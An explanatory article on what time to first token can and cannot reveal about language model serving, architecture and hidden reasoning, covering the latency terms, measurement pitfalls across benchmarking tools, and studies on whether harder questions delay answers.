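# What time to first token can and cannot show about how a language model works

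## What happens between sending a prompt and receiving the first token?

Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request to a language model and receiving the first token of its answer. Engineers who run chatbots and coding assistants track it because it determines how long users wait before text appears. Anyone with access to the model can also measure it, so people use it as evidence about systems whose owners publish little about them. They take a long delay as a sign that the model did hidden reasoning, or a short one as a sign that the server reused earlier work. Such a claim may concern the serving system (the machines and software around the model), the model's architecture (how its designers built it), or the content of its processing (what it computed about this prompt). The same delay can support one kind of claim without supporting the others, so it helps to know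 what the delay consists of.

### Basic terms

Language models work on tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. In *How does an LLM work?*, a page from the software company Modular's handbook, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." becomes ten tokens, including the full stop.

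A forward pass runs the input through all the model's layers and produces a probability for each possible next token. Sampling then picks one of those tokens. The system adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again to produce the next one.

Within each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it mixes into that token's representation. In almost all current chat models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values don't change once the model has computed them. Serving software therefore stores them in a KV cache. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, the cache reduces the growth of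 the attention work for generating n tokens from the cube of n to the square of n.

A model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the prompt tokens, largely in parallel, and fills the KV cache. In decode, it produces output tokens one after another, because each depends on the one before. With streaming, the server sends tokens as the model produces them; otherwise the whole response arrives at once, and TTFT equals the total response time.

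### One request, in order

The client, such as a browser or script, sends the prompt over the network to the provider. A front-end server checks the account, perhaps runs a safety check on the text, and routes the request to a machine that holds the model. If that machine is busy, the request waits. A request that queues behind other work has a long time to first token even when the engine processes it quickly once admitted (*A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*, 2026).

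The text also has to become tokens. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) describes the order in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving engines. The front end wraps each message in the role markers of a chat template and tokenizes the result on the CPU, the server's general-purpose processor. The GPU, the chip that does the model's arithmetic, then runs prefill and decode. The order differs in NVIDIA's Dynamo, which spreads requests over many GPUs and tokenizes each request before routing it, because the router takes account of what each machine already has in its cache.

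Next, a server that uses prompt caching checks whether the new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. If it does, the server reuses the KV cache it kept for that text. Yan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Mirage* that the match must start at the first token because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. If one word changes near the start of a long prompt, the server has to recompute everything from that word on.

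The cache lookup needs token numbers, so the server must tokenize the whole prompt even when it will reuse nearly all of it. Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues (2026), in *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving*, measured the effect on TTFT in vLLM on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. For a 130,000-token prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, tokenization made up 2% of the median TTFT when the cache was empty and 67% after a cache hit. For a 40,500-token prompt to the larger Qwen3 32B, the share rose from 1% to 49%. The shares rose because a cache hit removes most of the prefill but none of the tokenization, which does not involve the model.

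The CPU also handles web connections, schedules requests and launches each piece of work on the GPU. In *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) varied the number of CPU cores on servers with four or eight GPUs while other requests kept the machines busy. They kept the models, prompts and GPUs the same. With only one more core than GPUs, a test prompt's TTFT was 1.47 to 7.11 times as long as with plentiful cores, and some runs timed out.

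The model then runs prefill on whatever tokens the cache did not cover. A reasoning model may next generate hidden reasoning tokens before the visible answer. The *API Reference* from Groq, a company that sells access to models on its own chips, lists settings that keep the reasoning out of the response. Hidden tokens still take time because the model decodes them one at a time. Once the model generates the first visible token, the server turns it back into text and sends it to the user.

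Engineers disagree about where prefill ends. *Mind the Delay* (2026) includes producing the first output token in prefill, while *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) limits prefill to building the cache and adds one decode step for the token. This one-step difference can matter much less than the choice of which part of a response counts as "first".

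### The delay as a sum

Put together, the stages give:

**TTFT = network + queue + other serving overhead + prefill of uncached tokens + (hidden tokens × time per token) + first visible token**

Suruliraj's *What is time to first token (TTFT)?*, published by IBM, gives a shorter version that adds up queueing, prefill, generation of the first token, and network and API overhead. That works for a model that answers at once, but it omits hidden tokens, which can take longer than everything else combined. A thousand hidden tokens would add 22 seconds at the 22 ms per decode step that Modular's handbook assumes in its illustration, but less than a second at the pace of an example response in Groq's documentation, which has 556 output tokens in 463 ms, or about 0.83 ms each.

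The first three terms lie outside the model. Network time depends on geography and the user's connection, queueing time depends on other people's requests, and the remaining overhead depends on the provider's software. This overhead can include loading the model into memory. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, reports loading time separately from the time spent on the prompt.

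The model's own computation consists of prefill and generating the hidden tokens and the first visible token, but how long this takes depends only partly on the model. Architecture and prompt length determine how many operations a forward pass needs, while the hardware and its other workloads determine how fast those operations run. Of the quantities that determine time to first token, only the number of hidden tokens can vary with how the model interprets a prompt of a given length.

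### How much work prefill takes

As a rule of thumb, the number of arithmetic operations in prefill is about 2 × active parameters × prompt tokens, plus an attention term. Under full attention, where every token attends to all earlier ones, that term grows with the square of the prompt length. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for any one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, they are a fraction of the total. The factor of 2 arises because each active weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, as Epoch AI, a research institute, notes in its estimate of prefill time.

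*LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting heart recordings, has the formula in full:

operations = 2PT + 4LdT² + 2dV

Here P is the number of parameters in the layers, T the number of prompt tokens, L the number of layers, d the length of the vector that represents each token, and V the size of the vocabulary. The last term is the computation needed to score the vocabulary once, which is tiny.

The rule still holds, though sources differ on the squared term. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) counts the operations for one token at a given position. Summing that count over a whole prompt gives 2LdT² for attention, half the figure above. The *LEAP-LLM* formula is higher because it counts every pair of tokens, including those in which a token would attend to a later one, which a causal model discards. Which count is more accurate for a given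 server depends on whether its software skips those pairs.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and a prompt of 500 tokens:

- The main term is 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 500 = 8 × 10¹² operations.
- With 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, plausible dimensions for a model of this size, attention adds about 0.13 × 10¹² on the larger count, less than 2%.
- At an effective 400 trillion operations a second, the whole takes about 20 ms.

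The rate in the example is an effective one because no chip sustains its advertised peak. *SLIM* (2026) estimates the time by dividing the number of operations by the product of the chip's peak rate and an efficiency factor, which has to come from calibration. *How To Scale Your Model* gives a peak of 197 trillion operations a second for one of Google's TPU v5e chips, so the example's rate implies a larger chip or several small ones.

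The squared term grows faster than the main term as prompts get longer, and for the model above the two are equal at roughly 30,000 tokens on the larger count and 61,000 on the smaller. Some models avoid part of this computation. Epoch AI reports that many families of open models have moved to more efficient designs.

Caching reduces the time needed to process a prompt. Siavashi and colleagues cite a study of about 4,300 coding-agent sessions in which the median call carried about 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones. On the smaller count, and at the same rate, our 8-billion-parameter model would need about 14 seconds to process all of those tokens from scratch, but about 0.17 seconds to process just the new ones. Attention from the new tokens to the cached ones, which caching does not remove, takes up most of the 0.17 seconds.

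Dividing operations by speed predicts measured TTFT well under simple conditions. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted this quotient plus a constant to the measured TTFT of a 7-billion-parameter model, over a range of prompt lengths and batch sizes, and found excellent agreement. The quotient is much less accurate on a server with other work in progress. In *Mind the Delay*, an estimate based on prefill speed had an average error of 85%, compared with 5% for one that simulated the batches of work on the machine.

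The rule also fails for short prompts, where fetching the model's weights from memory takes longer than multiplying. On a TPU v5e at 16-bit precision, this is the case until the prompt reaches about 240 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model's weights fill about 16 gigabytes at that precision, and one such chip reads 0.82 terabytes a second, so fetching them takes about 20 ms whether the prompt has five tokens or two hundred.

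### The terms in milliseconds

For most users, the network alone probably takes longer than the 20 ms of prefill in the example. Verizon's *IP Latency Statistics* for October 2026 give an average round trip of 33 ms within North America, 14 ms within Europe and 70 ms across the Atlantic. Those are pings between hubs on the company's own network, and a user's connection adds to them. Treo's *Round-Trip Time*, which uses data from Chrome users in the same month, gives a round trip of 92 ms for the median website on desktop and 147 ms on mobile. It takes each site's 75th percentile, so these figures lean towards slower connections.

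In Groq's example response, the request spent 37.5 ms in the queue and 0.68 ms on its 18 prompt tokens. Adding 0.83 ms for one output token brings the server's share of the TTFT to about 39 ms, of which the queue is 96%. This is one request in a manual and may not be typical. Groq's *Prometheus Metrics* defines the company's queue metric as all the time from receipt to the start of processing, including authorization, tokenization and internal network time. If the field in the example follows the same definition, some of the 37.5 ms was not spent waiting.

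Operators can measure the terms separately. vLLM, for instance, records queue, prefill and decode times. Yet even people with access to the machines can misread these measurements. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) split an 8-billion-parameter model between two computers on a Wi-Fi network, and in its first logs, the network appeared to account for 70% of the time per token. For most of that time, one computer was waiting for the other to finish its calculations. When the connection was tested by itself, the network's share was about 10%.

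Someone timing requests from outside can measure only the total delay, and different combinations of causes can produce the same total. A 20 ms increase could come from 500 more prompt tokens in the worked example, a slightly longer queue, or 24 hidden tokens generated at the speed in Groq's example.

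## How is time to first token measured, and what counts as the first token?

Anyone who measures TTFT has to decide when the clock starts and when it stops. It can start before the client connects to the server, when the client sends the request, when the request reaches the server, or when the GPU begins work. It can stop at the first sign of a response, the first piece of text, or the first piece of the answer. These choices determine which parts of the delay the measurement includes, so two people can correctly time the same response and report different numbers.

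### One response, several values

A streaming server sends its response in small messages called chunks. Most chunks carry text, but other things can arrive before any text does. Khare's *Your LLM's time to first token might be measuring your HTTP client* lists comments that keep the connection open, labels for the speaker's role, empty pieces of text and hidden reasoning data.

Take an invented example in which a reasoning model answers a question and the server streams the reasoning as well as the answer. The client spends 100 ms opening a connection and then sends the request, which takes 20 ms to reach the server and waits there for 50 ms before the GPU starts on it. The client then sees these events:

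| Event at the client | Time since it began to connect | Time since it sent the request |
|---|---|---|
| Response headers arrive | 150 ms | 50 ms |
| First byte of the body arrives, part of a keep-alive comment | 200 ms | 100 ms |
| First data chunk arrives, with a role label and no text | 300 ms | 200 ms |
| First reasoning text arrives | 320 ms | 220 ms |
| First answer text arrives | 1,520 ms | 1,420 ms |

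The largest of these values is 30 times the smallest, though they all describe the same response. The 50 ms figure includes no work by the model, because response headers only signal that a response is coming, and in this example they left the server 40 ms before the GPU started on the prompt.

This is a risk with general tools for testing websites, which time the first byte of a response. NVIDIA's *Metrics*, a guide to benchmarking language models, mentions that one such tool, k6, can provide TTFT from the timing events of a web request. That works only if the server sends nothing until the first token is ready. In the example, a first-byte timer would show 50 or 100 ms, depending on whether it counted the headers.

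A timer on the server gives a shorter time than one on the client. It starts 20 ms later, when the request arrives, and stops 20 ms earlier, when the first reasoning text leaves, so it measures 180 ms instead of 220 ms. If it started only when the GPU began processing the request, it would measure 130 ms.

If the provider hid the reasoning, a client that waits for the first text of any kind would report 1,420 ms instead of 220 ms, even though the model and what it computed would be the same.

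### The empty opening chunk

Some chat services open the stream with a chunk that labels the speaker as the assistant and contains an empty piece of text. In Python, empty text differs from None, the value that stands for "nothing here", so a script that checks only for None will count the empty chunk as the first token.

The script in Thought Eddies' *Gemini Hidden Reasoning*, a 2025 comparison of streaming speeds, does this. Its log gives GPT-3.5 Turbo a TTFT of 507 ms, but the chunk that arrived then was empty, and the first text came 7 ms later. For GPT-4o, the empty chunk arrived after 808 ms and the text 17 ms after that. The first chunks from two Gemini and two Claude models held between 5 and 25 characters. The same code therefore measured the time to an empty chunk for one provider and to text for the other two.

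In this log the mistake shortens the TTFT by only 1 or 2%, but its size depends on when the server sends the role label. If a server sent the label as soon as it accepted the request, the script would leave out queueing and prefill, along with any hidden reasoning that followed. Neither of the OpenAI models in the log is a reasoning model, so the log can't show how large the error would be for one.

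Even the first chunk with text may arrive after the model has generated more than one token, because a server can collect several tokens before sending any. When Thought Eddies asked the same models for a longer story, chunks averaged about 5 characters for the OpenAI models and more than 200 for the Gemini models. If the first chunk is large, the client's TTFT includes the time the model took to generate all of it.

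*Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) would require testers to state whether their TTFT ends at the first token of any kind or at the first non-empty one. The document is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and it expired in July 2026 without becoming a standard. It also mentions that some models begin their output with a white-space token. A line break, for example, counts as non-empty text even though the user sees nothing.

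### Timing a stream from the client

The most common method is to run a program that sends a request and times how long the first token of the streamed response takes to arrive. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut, 2026) used this method to compare models on a Mac Studio and on a server with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Its client started the timer immediately before sending the request.

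A TTFT measured from "immediately before sending" can still include the time it takes to connect, because many programming libraries open a connection and send the request in a single call. A new encrypted connection usually needs two round trips before the request can leave, which adds about 140 ms across the Atlantic, based on Verizon's figure of 70 ms per round trip. vLLM's benchmark code starts its clock just before such a call, so a request that needs a new connection will have a longer TTFT than one that reuses an open one. NVIDIA's *AIPerf Metrics Reference*, which documents the company's current benchmarking tool, lists separate measurements for looking up the server's address and connecting to it, and a field that shows whether the request reused a connection.

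The choice of clock can also affect the result. A computer's ordinary clock follows the time of day, and the system occasionally corrects it, which can move it forwards or backwards during a measurement. The script from Thought Eddies reads this clock, while vLLM's benchmark uses a monotonic clock, which only moves forwards. The corrections are usually too small to matter when measuring a delay of half a second, but a large one during the measurement can produce an absurd value, even a negative one.

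A client can also receive the first token on time but record it late. Khare found this problem in his own tool and reproduced it with a small server on the same computer as the client. The server sent a piece of text after 20 ms, waited another 180 ms, then sent a final message and closed the connection. When the client read data as it arrived, it recorded the text after a median of 25 ms over 20 trials. When it read data in blocks of 8 kilobytes, the median was 210 ms. The whole response was much smaller than 8 kilobytes, so the client waited for the end of the stream and in effect measured the total response time. The 185 ms difference arose without a model, and it is larger than many of the effects that people try to explain by what a model does.

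The first request after a server starts can be much slower than the rest. Brown notes in *LLM inference latency* that loading a model's weights onto the GPU can take tens of seconds. Testers therefore send a few warm-up requests and discard the results. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut sent the single word "test" after loading each model, and AIPerf can exclude an entire warm-up phase from its results.

A warm-up prompt should not share a long opening with the measured prompts, because it may fill the cache for them. Measured prompts that share an opening can also fill the cache for one another. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut made their prompts by repeating one short string until it reached each of ten lengths from 512 to 131,072 tokens, so every long prompt began with the text of the shorter ones. They don't state whether they turned prompt caching off. If the servers reused earlier work, the times for long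 prompts understate how long a full prefill would take.

### Timing without a stream

If a service doesn't stream, a tester can still estimate TTFT by limiting the response to one token and timing the whole exchange. Because the response arrives all at once, the client can't mistake an empty chunk for text. However, the total includes any work the server does to finish the response, such as counting tokens for billing.

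With very long prompts, total request time can approximate TTFT even if the output limit is more than one token. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut allowed 100 output tokens, and at the longest prompt length TTFT still made up between 92.7% and 99.3% of the total time. But with short prompts, generating 100 tokens can easily take longer than processing the prompt.

Measuring time to first token by limiting the response to one token doesn't work for reasoning models if the limit also covers reasoning tokens. The model uses its one token before it reaches the answer, so the response may contain no text. The tester has then measured roughly the time to the first reasoning token, which doesn't show how long a user would wait for an answer.

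### Durations reported by the server

Some servers time their own work and report the result. vLLM's benchmark has fields for the TTFT and queueing time that the server reports, alongside the TTFT that the client measures. The difference between the two TTFTs is the delay that arose between client and server. In the invented example, the client measures 220 ms and the server measures 180 ms, so the network round trip took 40 ms.

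This works with durations but not with times of day. Two machines' clocks can easily disagree by more than 40 ms, so subtracting the client's send time from the server's receipt time may give a meaningless result. A duration is measured on a single clock, so it doesn't matter whether that clock is set correctly.

A server-side figure still depends on which part of the service measures it. Gaikwad distinguishes the engine that runs the model, the gateway that checks accounts and filters text, and a larger system that may also search for documents or use tools. A timer in the engine leaves out the time taken by a safety check in the gateway, even though the provider runs both and the user waits for both. Someone outside the company can't see where the timer is and has to rely on the documentation.

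### Timing a model on one's own GPU

Researchers who run a model themselves can put timers between its stages to measure how much of the delay was prefill and how much was reasoning. But these timers can be wrong because the CPU and GPU work independently. When a program calls for a forward pass, the CPU queues the calculations for the GPU and moves on to the next line of code, often before the GPU has finished. If that line reads the clock too early, the timer measures only how long the CPU took to queue the work.

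In the earlier example of a 20 ms prefill, suppose the CPU needs 2 ms to hand the work to the GPU. If the program read the clock right after the handoff, it would measure a prefill of 2 ms. The other 18 ms would be counted in whichever later stage first had to wait for a result from the GPU, making that stage look slower than it was. To prevent this, the program has to synchronize before it reads the clock, which means making the CPU wait until the GPU has finished.

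Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in *AURAL*, a study of models that take speech as input and answer in text. They ran 256 examples one at a time on a single NVIDIA H800 GPU and synchronized the GPU at the end of each stage. They also recorded the time of every token right after the CPU read its number, which needed no extra synchronization because the CPU can't read the number until the GPU has produced it.

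They started timing after the CPU had decoded the audio and tokenized the prompt, and stopped at the first visible token of the answer. Leaving out the CPU's work made sense because it was the same for every model in the comparison. Leaving it out would be a poor choice in a study of caching, since tokenization can make up most of the TTFT after a cache hit.

The results also show how much the stopping point can matter. A version of the model that wrote out its reasoning took 1.218 seconds on average to reach the answer: about 0.05 seconds for prefill, 1.099 for the reasoning and 0.069 for the markers around it. A version that answered directly took 0.050 seconds, almost all of it prefill. By this measure, the reasoning version took 24 times as long. If the clock had stopped at the first token of any kind, both would have taken about 0.05 seconds.

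Wang and colleagues tested a third version, which reasons in vectors that it passes back to itself and doesn't write down. It reached the answer in 0.103 seconds, nearly 12 times as fast as the version with written reasoning. If the clock stopped at the first token of any kind, this version would still take about 0.10 seconds, because it produces no reasoning tokens before the answer. It would then appear twice as slow as the version with written reasoning.

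### How the tools define it

Benchmarking tools differ on what counts as the first token. vLLM's code for plain text completion stops timing at the first chunk that has an entry for output, though the text may be empty, according to a comment in the code. It skips keep-alive comments and chunks that contain only token counts. AIPerf ignores chunks with no content or with an empty string. An older edition of NVIDIA's *Metrics* describes the same rule for GenAI-Perf, which AIPerf replaced, and for LLMPerf.

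AIPerf has two metrics for models that reason. Its "time to first token" ends at the first non-empty text, even if that text is reasoning, while its "time to first output token" ends at the first text that isn't reasoning. In the invented example, they would be 220 ms and 1,420 ms.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the measurements that software reports about itself, defines a different pair of metrics in its *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics*. The client's metric is the time to the first chunk, which is a more accurate name for what a client can observe. The server's metric is the time to the first token. According to Brown, both still have "Development" status, so the definitions may change.

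*Time to first token*, a glossary entry for SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark, mixes the two meanings. It describes TTFT in everyday language as the pause before the first piece of the answer, then defines it technically as the delay until the server returns the first generated token. These are the same for a model that answers without reasoning first, but they would differ by more than a second for the speech model with written reasoning.

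| Tool or study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Does a reasoning token stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM benchmark, text completion | Just before the client sends the request | First chunk with an output entry, even an empty one | Yes, if the server streams it |
| NVIDIA AIPerf, time to first token | When the client starts the request | First non-empty chunk | Yes, if the server streams it |
| NVIDIA AIPerf, time to first output token | When the client starts the request | First non-empty text that isn't reasoning | No, if the server labels it |
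| OpenTelemetry, client | When the client issues the request | First chunk received | Yes, if the server streams it |
| OpenTelemetry, server | On the server | First token generated | Yes, read literally |
| SemiAnalysis InferenceX | When the user submits the request | First generated token returned | Yes, read literally |
| Khare's LLMTraceFX | When the client starts the request | First non-empty visible text of the answer | No |
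| Wang and colleagues | After the CPU has prepared the input | First visible token of the answer | No |

AIPerf can distinguish reasoning from the answer only if the server puts them in separate fields. When Thought Eddies requested Gemini's thoughts from Google's service, the thoughts arrived in the same field as the story, separated only by markers in the text. AIPerf defines text in that field as output, so both of its metrics would stop timing at the first thought.

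Programs can also use the same name for different measurements. When AIPerf exports its results to other monitoring software, it reports its TTFT as OpenTelemetry's "time to first chunk". AIPerf skips empty chunks, but a program that follows OpenTelemetry's wording would stop timing at the first chunk even if it was empty. For the response in the invented example, a chart could therefore show 220 ms from AIPerf and 200 ms from the other program under the same label.

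Whether the first token is a reasoning token or an answer token also affects what a TTFT limit restricts. NVIDIA reports that in MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark, the interactive test of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 requires a TTFT 1.3 times shorter than the standard server test does. A limit on the time to the first reasoning token would mainly restrict queueing and prefill, while applying it to the first answer token would also restrict how long the model could reason.

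Some tools calculate other figures from TTFT. AIPerf divides the number of prompt tokens by TTFT and reports the result as "prefill throughput", although its TTFT also includes network and queueing time. For the 500-token prompt with a 20 ms prefill, the true rate is 25,000 tokens a second. If the client waited 100 ms for the first token, AIPerf would report 5,000. Someone who took that number as a property of the model would underestimate its prefill speed by a factor of five.

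## Does a model take longer to start answering a harder question?

When a model answers directly, a slow first token usually doesn't mean that the question was hard, because a forward pass takes about the same time for any two questions of equal length. Harder questions do tend to take longer when the model reasons first, because it writes more tokens before it answers.

### Why difficulty doesn't slow a forward pass

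Some programs take longer on harder problems because they keep working until they find a solution. A program that looks for a factor of a number by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on finishes sooner with 15 than with 221. A standard transformer instead passes every token once through a fixed number of layers, whose matrices also have a fixed size. After the last layer the model has a result, even if it is a poor one.

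Suppose a user sends two prompts of 20 tokens each. One asks for the capital of France, and the other asks for a one-word verdict on an unresolved mathematical conjecture. For both prompts, every layer multiplies 20 vectors by the same weight matrices and compares the same number of token pairs. The model therefore does the same number of multiplications and additions, though on different values. This is why the prefill formula includes the number of tokens but not their meaning.

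Uncertainty doesn't delay the first token either. The model might give "Paris" a probability of 99% and divide the probability almost evenly between "yes" and "no" for the conjecture, but both distributions take the same number of operations to compute, and sampling draws a single token in both cases. If two possible answers compete inside the model, they do so within that fixed amount of arithmetic.

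Hard questions are often longer, though, and longer prompts take longer to process. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, each additional 100 tokens adds about 4 ms of prefill once the prompt is long enough for arithmetic to be the bottleneck. Someone who compares a one-line trivia question with a page-long exam problem will therefore find a longer time to first token for the exam problem even if difficulty has no effect.

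### What a model can do without writing anything down

The equal-computation argument would matter less if models could answer only trivial questions without first writing out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. For *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to prevent the models from writing a chain of thought.

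Difficulty was measured by how long a person needs to answer a question with a calculator, pencil and paper. These times came from existing measurements for some benchmarks, and from small trials or Claude Opus 4.7's estimates for others. A curve of success rate against human time, fitted for each model, gave the human time at which the model's success rate was 50%. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. The 50% time has doubled roughly once a year since 2019, although the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days.

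The study measured accuracy, not latency, so it contains no evidence that models answer hard questions as fast as easy ones. The reason to expect similar speed is the architecture. Together, the accuracy results and the architecture suggest that a model can sometimes answer a question that would take a person three minutes with about the same delay as an equally long question that would take one second.

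Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty in tokens, by taking the shortest successful reasoning from eight attempts by o3-mini, an older reasoning model. On this scale GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens. At 22 ms per token, writing that many before answering would add 33 seconds to the delay. A model that answers correctly without writing them avoids this added delay, so a short delay doesn't show that the question was easy.

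The three-minute figure doesn't describe one forward pass exactly, because some benchmarks required longer answers or several turns, and therefore many passes. Others tested factual recall, so a model may have remembered what a person would have had to work out. The researchers also say they measured how much models could reason without showing it, not how much they actually do.

### When the content of a prompt does change the time

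Two equally long prompts take nearly, but not exactly, the same time to process, because the chips and a few model designs make the time depend on more than length.

One such design is early exit, in which a network stops before its last layer if an intermediate layer already gives a confident answer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several designs that decide while running how much to compute. If a 32-layer model stopped after layer 24, it would save at most a quarter of the time, or 5 ms of a 20 ms prefill. The real saving could be smaller, since later tokens may need keys and values from the skipped layers. But if easy questions triggered early exits more often, their answers would start sooner.

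Looped models run the same layers several times. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studies Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Every token takes longer than it would with a single pass, but the version in the study always uses four loops, so its timing reveals no more about difficulty than a standard model's. Another looped model, Huginn, can repeat a block of four layers a variable number of times. If a server chose 16 repetitions for easy questions and 64 for hard ones, the repeated part would take four times as long on the hard ones. It isn't clear that the extra repetitions would help, since Ouro's answers didn't improve when Kirin gave it more loops on questions that looked hard.

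Ouro and Huginn are small research models. Companies that sell access to closed models seldom publish enough for an outsider to know whether those models use early exit or looping.

By contrast, mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek's, are widely used. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, of which each token uses four. Each token takes the same amount of arithmetic in every prompt, but some experts may receive many more tokens than others. If the experts are on different GPUs, the layer can't finish until the busiest GPU does.

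For instance, a 500-token prompt requires 2,000 expert computations in each such layer, or 250 per GPU if they are spread evenly over eight GPUs. If one GPU received 375, the experts' share of the work could take up to 50% longer. However, developers train models to avoid large imbalances, and there's no obvious reason why a hard question's tokens would be spread less evenly than an easy one's. The imbalance is more likely to depend on the prompt's subject or language, and on other users' tokens if the server processes them at the same time.

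The last exception applies to any model that runs on GPUs. The power a chip uses depends partly on the values it multiplies. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that changing the values in matrices of the same size changed the power used by an NVIDIA A100 by up to 67%. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, also found notable differences. This can affect speed because a GPU that reaches its power limit lowers its clock frequency. Ujeniya found that multiplication on an NVIDIA A40 with a 300-watt limit was slowest with random data.

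Horace He, an engineer, published a script for testing this effect under the username Chillee in *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (Chillee, 2024). It multiplies two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices and changes only their entries, such as random numbers, all twos or all zeros. Gu and colleagues point out that ordinary GPU software generally doesn't skip multiplications by zero, so the zeros don't reduce the number of operations.

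The effect on time is much smaller than the effect on power. Tao and colleagues cite one earlier test in which random data made multiplication on an A100 about 4% slower and another that found no change. In their own tests the values affected the time, but they couldn't determine whether power, clock speed or memory was responsible. A 4% change would add 0.8 ms to a 20 ms prefill. The difference between two real prompts is probably even smaller, since both pass through the same weights and neither fills the matrices with zeros.

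### Why harder questions do slow reasoning models

A reasoning model can write more tokens before its answer when the question is harder. At 22 ms per token, writing 200 tokens for an easy question would take 4.4 seconds, and writing 2,000 for a hard one would take 44 seconds. Each forward pass would take about the same time for both questions, but the hard one would need ten times as many passes. TTFT would not include this difference if it were measured only to the first reasoning token.

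The number of reasoning tokens also depends on settings unrelated to the question. Wei et al. (2026), in *Exstill*, note that providers sell reasoning effort as a setting, which for OpenAI's models ranges from "none" to "max". *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) compares models on the same tasks with reasoning turned on and off, and reports that reasoning made some of them more than ten times slower. One Qwen model produced 21 times as many tokens with reasoning on, and reasoning lowered the success rate of some Qwen models.

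More reasoning tokens don't necessarily make an answer much better. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that higher effort often improved accuracy only slightly, and that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running models with reasoning enabled.

A service can also send the question to a different model. According to Wei et al., GPT-5 routes each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on how complex the request is and which tools it needs. If a small change in wording makes the answer start ten seconds later, the router may have sent the question to the slower model. The delay would then reflect the router's estimate of difficulty, which could be wrong.

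### A test on doctoral entrance exams

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026) timed four reasoning models on 433 hard multiple-choice questions in electrical and computer engineering. They asked each question in Persian and English, which gave 866 responses per model. All four models took longer when they got the answer wrong, and the researchers suggest that latency partly reflects difficulty.

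A script submitted the questions through Perplexity, a website that offers models from several companies, and timed each response until it was complete. The prompt asked only for the number of the correct option, so most of the measured time probably passed before the answer began. The times also include queueing, network delay and any web searches, since the researchers didn't turn search off.

About 40% of the questions came with a figure, such as a circuit diagram. The models took longer on these and got them wrong more often. This could make wrong answers slower on average even if right and wrong answers took equally long among questions of the same type. The table gives the median times in seconds and the share of wrong answers that were to questions with a figure, calculated from the published accuracies.

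| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Questions without a figure | Questions with a figure | Share of wrong answers on questions with a figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.7 | 89.1 | 41.2 | 98.1 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.2 | 59.7 | 25.9 | 72.9 | 52% |
| Grok 4 | 24.3 | 94.3 | 17.4 | 133.6 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.2 | 67.8 | 41.0 | 66.5 | 64% |

Only 30 to 36% of right answers were to questions with a figure, so figures must explain part of the gap. If they explained all of it, the median time for wrong answers would fall between the medians for questions with and without a figure. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers took a median of 67.8 seconds, slightly longer than its answers to questions with a figure, even though more than a third of those wrong answers were to questions without one. GPT-5's median of 89.1 seconds for wrong answers also seems high, since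 nearly half of those questions had no figure. Figures could explain much more of Grok 4's gap, because it took almost eight times as long on questions that had them.

The remark about difficulty is plausible, but these timings don't establish it. A model that couldn't answer from memory might have searched the web, which would also make wrong answers slower. The number of successful attempts out of eight would also be a better measure of a question's difficulty than whether a single answer was wrong. All eight attempts succeeded for 209 questions, and none did for 28. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad released the individual answers and times, so someone could check whether, among questions without a figure, those that most attempts got wrong were also slower.

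Even if they were, the result would concern how long the models reasoned or searched before answering. It wouldn't show that any single forward pass took longer.

### Counting tokens instead of seconds

Researchers who want to compare a model's effort with a person's can avoid many of these problems by counting reasoning tokens. De Varda and colleagues did this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, November 2025). Across four areas of reasoning, the length of a model's chain of thought predicted how long people took to answer. This held for individual questions within a task and for differences between tasks.

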